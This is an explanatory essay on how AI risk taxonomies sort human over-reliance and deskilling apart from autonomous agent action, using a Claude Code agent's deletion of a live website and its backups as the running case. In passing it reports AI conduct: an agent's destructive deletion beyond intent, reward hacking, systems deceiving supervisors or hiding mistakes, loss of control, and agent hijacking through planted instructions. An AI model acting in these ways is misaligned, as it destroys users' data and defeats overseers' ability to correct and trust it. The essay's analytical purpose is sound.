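# How AI risk taxonomies classify human over-reliance and autonomous AI action

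## The two meanings of autonomy and the terms used in risk taxonomies

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into categories. Auditors use taxonomies to plan tests, policymakers use them to write rules, and researchers use them to compare findings. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) report that at least 74 exist. Two groups of risk are hard to classify because both are called "autonomy". The first is that people trust AI systems too readily, lose skills and hand over decisions. The second is that AI systems act over many steps without direction and may escape human control.

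An accident in early 2026 involved both human over-reliance and autonomous AI action. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer and the founder of DataTalks.Club, was updating a website with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs code. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it deleted the live system. Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion also erased 2.5 years of records and the database snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups, and that Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes from end to end.

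Grigorev's accident can be described as a fault in the system, since an agent ran destructive commands against the wrong target, or as a lapse by the person, since nobody read the plan closely enough to stop it. The OECD entry *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, mentions both the destructive commands and the over-reliance. The accident required both a system-side risk, which lies in what an AI system does or is able to do, and a human-side risk, which lies in how people use, trust or depend on AI.

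### Human autonomy and system autonomy

The word autonomy joins the Greek for "self" and "govern", and Greek political thinkers applied it to cities that ruled themselves. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) recounts how Kant later linked it to the reason of individual persons. Philosophers since then have widened it to include living by desires and values that are authentically one's own. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), people set the goals and rules of an "autonomous" system from outside, and the system works out how to pursue them as conditions change. A conveyor belt is not autonomous even in this sense, because its designers fix the means as well as the goal.

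The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines human autonomy as a capacity for self-rule with two elements, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both are supported by competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation. These distinctions matter for classification because AI can damage one part without damaging the others. A manipulative chatbot undermines authenticity, while a worker who no longer understands a task that an AI system does for them has lost competence, even though nobody has deceived them.

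Philosophers disagree about when a person has lost autonomy. Formosa divides the theories into procedural and substantive ones. In procedural theories, autonomy depends on how a person comes to a decision. In Harry Frankfurt's version, people act autonomously if they act on desires they want to have. In substantive theories, autonomy also depends on what the person decides or values. Suppose an employee hands every decision to an AI assistant and, on reflection, is glad to. The employee may be autonomous under a procedural theory, but under a substantive one the arrangement can conflict with their dignity however they feel about it. Both kinds of theory usually require competence, so losing a skill can count as a loss of autonomy under either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that research on how people interact with AI has no agreed definition of autonomy, and that this makes effects on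 it hard to measure.

System autonomy is easier to define. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without user involvement. The scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. At A.1, a single task is automated. Degrees of autonomy are also commonly described by the person's role in the decision. In Formosa's terms, a human is in the loop if the machine waits for a person to choose, on the loop if a person may step in but the machine will otherwise act, and out of the loop if no one can step in.

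"Autonomy risk" can therefore mean too little human autonomy or too much system autonomy. Formosa argues that the two can rise together, as when a robot takes over a chore and frees its owner for more valuable ends. He reports that writers on AI ethics often assume instead that delegating a decision to an AI transfers some autonomy from the human to the machine. Both kinds of autonomy can also be low, which matters at least as much for a taxonomy. A chatbot that takes no action in the world has very little system autonomy, but it can still manipulate its users or make them dependent. If a taxonomy has an "autonomy" category and doesn't specify which meaning it uses, that category will include both kinds of risk.

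### Automation bias, over-reliance and deskilling

The vocabulary for human-side risks predates modern AI and comes largely from the study of control rooms, cockpits and ships. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants in which a computer ran normal operations and a human operator had to take over when something went wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become an inexperienced one, yet taking over requires more skill than usual because the process is already behaving abnormally. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so closer watching does not solve the problem. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more information than the operator, so the operator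 cannot check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people relate to automation. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse means that designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives a case of misuse similar to Grigorev's. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before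 running aground. As an example of disuse, the paper describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers altogether.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and when faults are rare, even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. If a system catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of sound cases, and faults occur once in a thousand cases, then 100,000 cases will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will also ignore the warnings of real faults.

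Parasuraman and Riley's term "misuse" now causes confusion because most writing on AI risk uses the word for deliberate harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, uses it for people who intentionally deploy AI to hurt others. Parasuraman and Riley use it for people who trust a machine too much but intend no harm. "Over-reliance" is a clearer term for this.

Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is something they feel. It adds that over-reliance is usually unintended and comes from expectations that do not match the system. Good results can hide it. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a user accepts all 100 answers. The user scores 90%, perhaps better than they would have managed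 alone, but has caught none of the ten errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes such a user as merely complying, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. If a test counted only the incorrect advice people accepted, someone who rejected everything would look perfectly vigilant. A fair test must therefore also count the correct advice they rejected, a point that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes about work tests in particular.

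Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output and discount evidence against it, is one cause of over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) credits the concept to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. The bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Researchers can isolate errors of commission by having people judge a case alone and then again with the machine's output in view. *Stuck on Suggestions* takes from an earlier review the idea of counting cases in which a person switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output, a change that ignorance alone cannot explain.

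Deskilling is the loss of a skill over time because a machine now does the work that exercised it. Bainbridge used "deskilled" to describe jobs that automation had reduced to monitoring, and worried about the effect on workers' status as well as their competence. Later writers mostly apply the word to people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for the gradual loss of skills among people who supervise AI, and extends Bainbridge's argument from plant operators to users of AI agents.

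Over-reliance, automation bias and deskilling often occur together, but they can also occur separately. If a vendor overstates a product's accuracy, a customer who reasons soundly from the published figure will over-rely on it without any bias. A pilot whose autopilot deserves complete trust does not over-rely on it, but may still forget how to land by hand. Grigorev's own account shows that he over-relied on AI. It is unclear whether automation bias was the cause, since he may have skipped the check to save time. There is no sign of deskilling, as he has since gone back to running the destructive commands himself.

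### AI agents, tool use and loss of control

AI agents have no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare definitions from two companies. OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes independence from the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and choice of tools. In Bengio and colleagues' glossary, which combines most of these elements, an agent performs complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and acts on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. The last condition is debatable because it makes high autonomy part of the definition, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a setting that designers can adjust. An assistant that can delete a database but asks permission before every command is an agent under the second view but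 may not be under the first. The second view is more useful for discussing risk because it lets one ask how much autonomy a given agent should have.

A tool is a function that an agent can call to fetch information or change something outside itself. Grigorev's agent called Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written instructions. With tools, an agent can carry out a bad command directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until someone acts on it.

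Agents also act in many steps, so small error rates compound. If each step has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, and the agent never repairs its mistakes, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real agents do correct some of their errors, so this figure illustrates the risk of long chains rather than estimating any product's performance. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents also produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The number of steps, a property of the system, thus affects how well people supervise it. Human oversight, meaning the monitoring, approval and correction of AI by people, can fail because of the system or the supervisor.

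Loss of control means something much more severe than an agent making a damaging error. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their definition covers active loss of control, in which systems behave in ways that undermine human control. They distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people give up control by relying on AI for decisions and important social functions. Active loss of control would require capable systems, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Grigorev's agent made an error, but he got his data back in about a day, and nothing suggests that the agent resisted correction.

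### Sorting rules

A taxonomy needs a rule for sorting risks into categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 frameworks and found four in use: sorting by what can go wrong, by the stage of a system's life at which a risk surfaces, by where the risk originates, and by the ethical principle at stake. A survey in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes another scheme, based on accountability, with categories such as diffusion of responsibility and wilful indifference.

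The choice of classification rule can put the same risk in very different categories. One example is the risk that an operator stops reading an agent's plans and a faulty plan deletes important records.

*Astra* (2026) classifies risks by their causes, with separate entries for timing, responsible party and intent. It places over-reliance at the usage stage, after development and deployment. The scheme assigns a failure to the AI system if the flaw is intrinsic to the design, and to the end user if the harm comes from intentional human action. An operator who carelessly lets a bad plan through fits neither description well, so the responsible party is harder to classify than the timing.

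Sorting by mechanism classifies a risk by how it unfolds. The entry would describe a sequence in which the agent mistakes its target, the plan looks routine, the operator approves it without careful checking, and a tool call carries it out. Automation bias might appear as one step and unchecked tool use as another. This captures the interaction between person and machine better than sorting by source, but the entry could fit under several headings.

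A harm-based taxonomy classifies the incident by what was lost, so the heading would cover the missing data and the website outage but mention neither the operator nor the agent. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a harm-based taxonomy from DeepMind that has a group for human autonomy and integrity, but deleted records do not obviously belong in it. That group would be the natural place if the same operator had gradually lost the ability to run their own servers.

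Many taxonomies don't classify their entries by a single rule. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticize catalogues that list dataset bias (a mechanism), discriminatory outcomes (a harm) and a lack of diversity in the development team (a root cause) as if they were the same type of item. The terms defined above could easily be mixed in the same way. If one list included "automation bias", "loss of human autonomy" and "poor operator training", an auditor using it could count a single accident three times.

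Galdon Clavell and colleagues think that audit, policy and software development each need their own rule, and this seems right, because a rule also suggests who should act. Naming the user in a category suggests training and closer review, while naming the system suggests limits on what the agent can do. Grigorev took both approaches after the accident. He now reviews every plan by hand and has set up delete protections to limit the damage if he misses a bad one.

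## Taxonomies that give human reliance and AI agents separate categories

Over-reliance and unsafe agents call for different action, so the simplest solution is to give each its own category. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research database, and the Eticas taxonomy, which an AI auditing company built for its own work, both do this. The MIT team sorts risks mainly by their effects, while Eticas sorts them by how its auditors would test for them.

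### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Its domain taxonomy sorts them by effect into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and its causal taxonomy sorts them by origin.

Human reliance belongs to domain 5, human-computer interaction, which has only two subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* currently defines subdomain 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", to cover people who trust AI, rely on it or treat it as human, and who become emotionally or materially dependent on it or expect the wrong things of it. Harm can follow when someone exploits that trust to collect personal information, or when a person turns to AI in a medical emergency that it cannot handle. The definition is broader than over-reliance in the strict sense, because it includes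 a man who withdraws from his friends because he prefers a chatbot's company, even if he understands exactly what the chatbot can do.

Subdomain 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. In either case, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". The mention of enfeeblement makes 5.2 the best fit for deskilling, although the definition doesn't use that word.

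On the system side, domain 7 covers safety, failures and limitations. Four of its subdomains matter most for autonomous action:

- **7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.** Developers may introduce the conflict by accident. In reward hacking, for example, a system earns a high score in training without doing the task the score was meant to measure. The subdomain also covers systems that use deception or manipulation to gain power or copy themselves.
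- **7.2, AI possessing dangerous capabilities.** These are abilities that raise the potential for mass harm, such as cyber-offence, weapons development and persuasion. The harm may come about through a malicious person, a misaligned system or a plain malfunction.
- **7.3, lack of capability or robustness.** The system fails to perform reliably when conditions vary.
- **7.6, multi-agent risks.** Several systems interact and end up in conflict, in collusion or in a failure that spreads from one to the next. They need not have opposed goals. Two self-driving cars may both intend to let an ambulance through and still block it, because they learned different national conventions for giving way.

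Subdomain 7.6 is the only one named after agents, and it covers only their interactions. None is named after tool use or multi-step action, so where most agent risks belong depends on what goes wrong. An agent might manage a company's email and orders. If it misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder, or fails a long task because small errors accumulate, the risk fits 7.3. If it hides messages that would reveal a mistake, 7.1 fits better. Tools can bring a risk under 7.2, whose definition includes capabilities that a system accesses or that people provide, but only if the tools add to the system's potential for mass harm. A runaway exchange of orders with a supplier's agent belongs in 7.6. If an attacker plants instructions in an incoming email, the risk belongs in a different domain, under 2.2, because the attack exploits a security vulnerability.

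An advantage of this arrangement is that most of the subdomains apply whether or not anyone calls the system an agent, but a reader interested in agents has to look in at least five places. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), Version 4 added nine frameworks, including one on AI agents that run scientific experiments, but the number of subdomains stayed at 24.

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk in three ways. *Entity* records whether a human's or an AI system's decision or action caused the risk. *Intent* records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each also has an "other" option for risks with a different or unclear answer. A system that deceives its supervisors as a means to some goal is coded as AI and intentional. Grigorev's accident would get two codes,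 both post-deployment. The agent's deletion of the website is AI and unintentional, and his choice to let it run the changes from end to end is human and unintentional.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by their effects, so a risk's category can be very different from what its name suggests. PromptRiskDB's *Humans might increasingly hand over control to misaligned AI systems* reproduces one such record from the MIT database. The risk comes from *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a 2023 discussion paper from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its original category was "Loss of control". According to the quoted passage, organizations already use misaligned systems, such as medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, yet hand over more control to them, often because they are cheaper than people or at least as effective. MIT's coders filed the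 risk under 5.2, with a human as the entity, no intent, and timing "other".

That decision seems right. No system in the passage resists correction or escapes, so the loss of control is passive, not active. But someone who searched only domain 7 for loss of control would miss the passage, even though it describes the systems as misaligned, which is the subject of 7.1. The coders assign each risk to the single most relevant subdomain, so their classification could reflect only half of the description.

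### Eticas and the rule of one test per risk

Eticas, which sells AI audits, has published the established part of its taxonomy for anyone to use but keeps most of its test methods and severity thresholds private. Galdon Clavell and colleagues disclose this commercial interest in their paper. The July 2026 version has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories, and reflects audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the structure "a residue of practice", which suggests that another firm's audits might have produced a different one.

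The category "Autonomy and Agency" covers the relationship between people and AI: over-reliance, automation bias, deskilling and the loss of meaningful human control. "Agentic AI" covers systems that plan for themselves, call external tools, carry out sequences of actions and interact with other agents, with less human involvement than usual. It has one sub-group for autonomous actions and tool use and another for interactions among agents. One example is an agent with permission to delete things that interprets an instruction too broadly, which is close to what happened to Grigorev's website. Galdon Clavell and colleagues specify that Agentic AI concerns technical risk "regardless of the human relationship", so an agent that deletes the wrong database belongs there whether or not its supervisor was careful.

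The number of subcategories depends on how auditors would test the risks. A risk is split in two if it would need two different assessment methods, and two risks are merged if they would always be tested together.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate such a test with an example from privacy. It measures the share of trials in which a model reveals an email address that someone has put into its context, the text it is given to work from. In published benchmark results, GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, revealed the address in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a model disclosing an address, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The auditors convert each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and grade the system by the worst of them, which here gave an E, the lowest grade. An average would have hidden the fact that the model's refusals held up only when the prompt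 contained no such examples.

A test like this needs a model and a set of prompts. An auditor can test an agent in a similar way, by giving it an ambiguous instruction and deletion rights in a copy of the live system and recording what it removes. Over-reliance cannot be tested this way because it is the user's behaviour. The auditor would have to recruit people who do the job, show them a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, and record which ones they accept. Testing for deskilling would take longer, because the auditor would need to measure people's unaided performance, let them work with the system for months, and then measure it again.

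Under the Eticas rule, over-reliance, deskilling and unauthorized deletion should therefore be separate subcategories, but the rule doesn't require separate top-level categories for them. Eticas groups three kinds of bias under "Bias and Fairness", although one requires outcome statistics, another close reading of content and the third long-term monitoring. Human reliance and agents could likewise be two sub-groups of one category called "autonomy".

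The better reason to separate them at the top level is that auditors use the categories to decide what to examine. In the paper's example, an audit of a résumé-screening tool covers four categories, including fairness and privacy, and an audit of an autonomous vehicle adds three more, including Agentic AI. A résumé screener may take no actions itself, but a recruiter can still accept its rankings without thinking. With separate categories, the auditor can check the recruiter's reliance and skip the agent tests. Oddly, the paper's list for the résumé screener omits Autonomy and Agency, the obvious category for checking reliance.

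One explanation may be that Autonomy and Agency is unfinished. Eticas labels a concept "established" once it has a stable definition, links to other frameworks and a list of the ways the risk can appear. Until then the concept is "emerging" and stays in an internal version. Agentic AI entered the taxonomy as an emerging category with seven subcategories, and Eticas promoted it after it had gained links to other frameworks and been pilot tested. Autonomy and Agency has definitions and some links, but has not yet been validated in practice. Outsiders can therefore read the established entries on agents but not the subcategories on over-reliance.

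These labels are a poor guide to how well researchers understand the risks. Bainbridge described deskilling in 1983, and agents became a common product only around 2025, yet the agent category is the one labelled "established". Eticas measures readiness for an audit, and an agent's behaviour is probably easier to turn into a repeatable test than a user's. Even the "established" label doesn't mean that Eticas has run its full procedure, from test to final grade, on a category. It has done that only for parts of privacy and fairness, and for neither category discussed here. The argument that these two categories need different tests is therefore based on what such tests would have to measure, and not yet on published results.

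### The gap on agents in 18 frameworks

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their eight public categories with 18 outside frameworks, including laws, technical standards and research taxonomies. For each category and framework, they recorded whether any subcategory had a close or exact match, only a weaker match, or no match. Fairness, privacy and security each had close matches in ten or more frameworks. Agentic AI had close matches in five, only weaker matches in two (the EU AI Act and the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST), and no matches in the other eleven.

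Three of the five close matches were written specifically for agents: the certification standard AIUC-1 and guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance and the security group OWASP. The other two are IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 risk types that researchers drew from government regulations and company policies. According to the paper's discussion, which leaves out AIR 2024, every framework with direct coverage dates from 2025 or later. AIR 2024 is an exception in the paper's own table, though it does not change the overall pattern much.

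The explanation offered for the gap is that laws and standards take years to negotiate, while agents went from novelty to common product in about eighteen months. An auditor who checks an agent only against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, will miss risks, so the auditor also has to use one of the agent-specific documents.

The comparison should be read with some care, because Eticas's own auditors matched the frameworks by hand and describe the results as tentative, and because a company that sells audits benefits if public frameworks look incomplete. The entry for the MIT repository also seems too harsh. Eticas records no match between the repository and Agentic AI, yet 7.6 covers cascading failures among agents, which the Eticas sub-group on multiple agents is partly meant to cover. At least a weak match would be easy to defend. The wider finding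 is still plausible, because it depends mostly on publication dates, which anyone can check.

The comparison includes only the public categories, so it has no equivalent count for Autonomy and Agency. It therefore does not show whether the 18 frameworks cover over-reliance better or worse than agents.

IBM's Atlas, which Bagehorn and colleagues described in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), separates the two risks differently. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain that it is organized around the stages of a system's life (input, inference and output), with additional groups for non-technical risks and agents. The Atlas lists "over- or under-reliance" among the output risks, under value alignment. That makes some sense in a scheme based on stages, because people start to rely on a system when they read its output. But it puts a user's mistake alongside faults in the text itself, such as toxic language,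 and a developer could easily conclude that improving the output is enough to fix the problem. The agent group sorts risks by type of system rather than by stage, which keeps agents visible but adds a second sorting rule.

### The argument from different tests, remedies and experts

The strongest case for two categories is practical, because human-side and system-side risks require different tests, different mitigations and different experts to carry them out. Eticas has made the difference in tests into a rule, and the other two differences support that rule.

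Remedies for one risk can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. If a developer improves an agent until it almost never misreads an instruction, the risk of a wrongful deletion falls. But the people who supervise the agent now see fewer errors, have less reason to check and get less practice at doing the work themselves, so over-reliance and deskilling may both increase. A single score for both risks could improve even as over-reliance and deskilling got worse, while separate scores would show both changes.

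The two risks also require different expertise. Measuring automation bias requires people who can run experiments on human judgement, while limiting what an agent can delete requires software and security engineers. Elsewhere in their taxonomy, Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly separate deliberate attacks from accidental failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. A combined category would probably go to whichever team received it first, which in most technology companies would be the engineers.

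Each risk can also occur without the other. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a program that only displays a score has over-relied on a system with no tools and almost no autonomy. Two AI purchasing agents that bid a price up overnight can do damage even if no one trusts their judgement on any particular question. A single category for both risks would have to describe what these cases have in common, and it is hard to say what that is beyond the presence of AI.

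### The objection from subdomain 5.2

MIT's taxonomy does not keep human reliance and AI action apart. Subdomain 5.2 is on the human side, but its definition combines people delegating decisions with AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. This overlap occurs in the clearest example of separate categories, so the line between them may be in the wrong place.

MIT's coding supports the objection. Version 3 of the repository, from April 2025, contained 1,612 risks. For each subdomain, the coders reported the share of risks they attributed to a human, an AI system or "other", which includes risks whose cause is unclear.

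| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 29% | 26% | 45% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | 72% | 18% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 7% | 91% | 2% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 19% | 66% | 15% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 7% | 70% | 24% |

In the four system-side subdomains, AI systems cause roughly two-thirds or more of the risks. Over-reliance risks have human causes more often than AI causes, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. In subdomain 5.2, humans and AI cause almost equal shares of the risks, and the "other" category is larger than either.

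The best reply is that Slattery and colleagues designed the domain taxonomy, including 5.2, to classify risks by their effects, not their causes. A person who no longer controls the important decisions in their life has suffered the same loss whether they gave those decisions away or a system took them. The causal taxonomy records which of these happened, so anyone who wants only the cases of delegation can filter 5.2 for risks with a human as the entity.

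This only partly answers the charge of confusion. The entity code doesn't show which side of the distinction the 45% of risks coded "other" fall on. Domain 7 also follows the rule about effects only loosely, since possessing a dangerous capability is a property of a system and pursuing conflicting goals is a behavior. A system that takes decisions away from people against their wishes therefore fits 7.1 by its behavior and 5.2 by its effect, and the coder has to choose between them.

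Eticas has a smaller version of the same problem, because the same audit finding could fit descriptions in two of its categories. It lists the loss of meaningful human control under Autonomy and Agency, but one of its examples under Agentic AI is an agent that acts too fast for people to oversee each decision.

Still, this overlap is a reason to redraw subdomain 5.2, but only a weak reason to merge the rest. Under the Eticas rule, 5.2 should be two risks because auditing it takes two methods. An auditor has to observe people to find out how readily they delegate decisions, and has to test the system to find out whether it makes decisions that nobody authorized. An early draft of MIT's taxonomy was closer to this split, since it limited the subdomain to delegating essential decisions and the resulting loss of skills, autonomy or meaning. Restoring that wording would keep delegation beside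 over-reliance in domain 5 and move decisions that a system takes against people's wishes to 7.1.

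## Government and international frameworks that file the same risks differently

The MIT researchers and Eticas chose the purposes of their own taxonomies. Public bodies usually classify AI risks at the request of a government, summit or legislature, and that request affects which risks they include and how they categorize them.

### NIST's Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", covers problems that can arise between a person and a system: treating the system as human, automation bias, over-reliance, emotional entanglement and algorithmic aversion (avoiding a system that would have helped).

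The MIT and Eticas categories concern people who trust AI too much. NIST's category also includes experts who are needlessly averse to AI and so deprive themselves or others of its benefits. It therefore combines what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse. Grouping them is useful because a remedy for one can cause the other. If a hospital warns its radiologists about a program's mistakes, they may accept fewer wrong suggestions but also reject more correct ones. A team responsible for the whole category would have to measure both effects.

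The category's boundaries are less clear. NIST notes that automation bias can make other risks on the list worse, including confabulation, its term for false content that a system presents with confidence. In one of its examples of confabulation, a system invents part of a patient summary and doctors misdiagnose the patient. The harm depends on the doctors trusting the summary, so the case fits both entries. Such overlaps are likely because NIST labels some risks by outcome, some by object and others by source.

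The Profile has no category for agents or for loss of control. Grigorev's reliance on his agent would count as Human-AI Configuration, but the deletion doesn't clearly fit any category. Information Security covers attacks, and nobody attacked his website. Confabulation comes closest, since the agent mistook the live system for a disposable copy. But NIST defines confabulation as the production of false content, and the damage came from an action.

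NIST says it left out loss of control because the Profile covers only risks that had an empirical evidence base in July 2024, and excludes "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. NIST's definition of risk does not require this exclusion. It combines likelihood and severity, so an unlikely catastrophe could still count as a risk.

NIST did not apply the evidence rule evenly. The first risk on the list is that AI may help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST says this may happen "in the future", cites research in which language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine, and concedes that existing tools lack some of the capabilities it describes. The mandate doesn't explain this uneven treatment either. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told NIST to write the Profile, defined the most dangerous models partly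 by their potential to help with such weapons and partly by their potential to evade human control through deception. Perhaps NIST included weapons because researchers had already run experiments it could cite, even if the results were mostly reassuring.

A footnote in the Profile suggests grouping the twelve risks into technical risks (or malfunctions), misuse by humans (or malicious use), and ecosystem risks (or systemic risks). NIST derived this grouping partly from the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report. Human-AI Configuration appears only under misuse by humans, alongside weapons information and abusive imagery.

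This placement is hard to defend because "malicious use" cannot describe a doctor who trusts a bad summary or one who refuses to use the system, even though over-reliance is a misuse of automation in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST distinguishes risks that come from human abuse and misuse from those that "result from interactions between a human and an AI system". Human-AI Configuration belongs with the interactions, but the footnote has no group for them. NIST offers the grouping only as one possibility, so the problem matters mainly if an organization copies it into its own risk register, which might send over-reliance to the team that watches for criminals.

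NIST has since started a separate programme on agents. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, dated 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury lists the other steps of January and February 2026, including a request for information on securing agents and listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption. NIST also asked for comments on a concept paper about how to identify agents and authorize what they do. Bengio and colleagues mention NIST's evaluations of agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses hidden instructions to take over an agent.

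The announcement presents agents mainly as something to secure, identify and connect, and doesn't add them to the Profile's list of risks. It takes this approach because NIST wants the public to adopt agents with confidence and American industry to lead in setting the standards. A company is unlikely to connect an agent to its payments unless it knows which agent is acting and with whose permission. The risk that a supervisor stops reading an agent's plans isn't a security or identity problem, so for now it still belongs to a category that NIST wrote with chatbots and other content generators in mind.

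### The International AI Safety Report's three categories

Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same three groups as NIST's footnote but put over-reliance in a different one. Their report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. Its chapter on risks has three parts:

- **Malicious use** covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
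- **Malfunctions** cover unreliable systems, including agents, and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** cover effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy, such as automation bias and the decline of skills.

The categories depend roughly on whether someone intends the harm, a system fails to work as intended, or the harm follows from society's widespread use of AI.

Agent failures fit the second description well. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. They list reliability problems that any AI system can have, such as hallucination, and two that are specific to agents. These are failures in using tools, as when an agent exposes a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool, and conflict or poor coordination among several agents. The deletion of Grigorev's website, which has no clear place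 in NIST's Profile, would clearly count as a reliability problem.

Loss of control is also a malfunction if the system is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment can begin with a badly chosen goal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Misalignment can also begin when a system learns the wrong lesson from training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

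Bengio and colleagues' discussion of loss of control also includes cases where a person directs a system to undermine human control. The malfunction label fits these cases less well, because a system that escapes on its operator's instructions has done what the operator intended. The person might want to cause harm, which is malicious use under the report's own sorting rule. The person might instead have become so attached to an AI system that freeing it from restrictions seems like an ethical duty, and that case fits none of the three categories well.

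Calling automation bias systemic is also odd. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, but one nurse using one program can show automation bias. The label makes more sense for effects that are rare among users but affect many people in total. For example, their report cites OpenAI data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis.

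Some of the report's material on over-reliance and related risks is outside its section on human autonomy. Manipulation damages the authenticity of people's choices, but Bengio and colleagues cover it mainly under malicious use. In the section on malfunctions, they note that human professionals also make mistakes, but give users' uncritical trust in confident-sounding output as one reason to worry about AI failures in particular.

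The report's choice of risks reflects its mandate. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and the 2026 edition narrows this to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. That edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which appear in the 2025 edition and on NIST's list.

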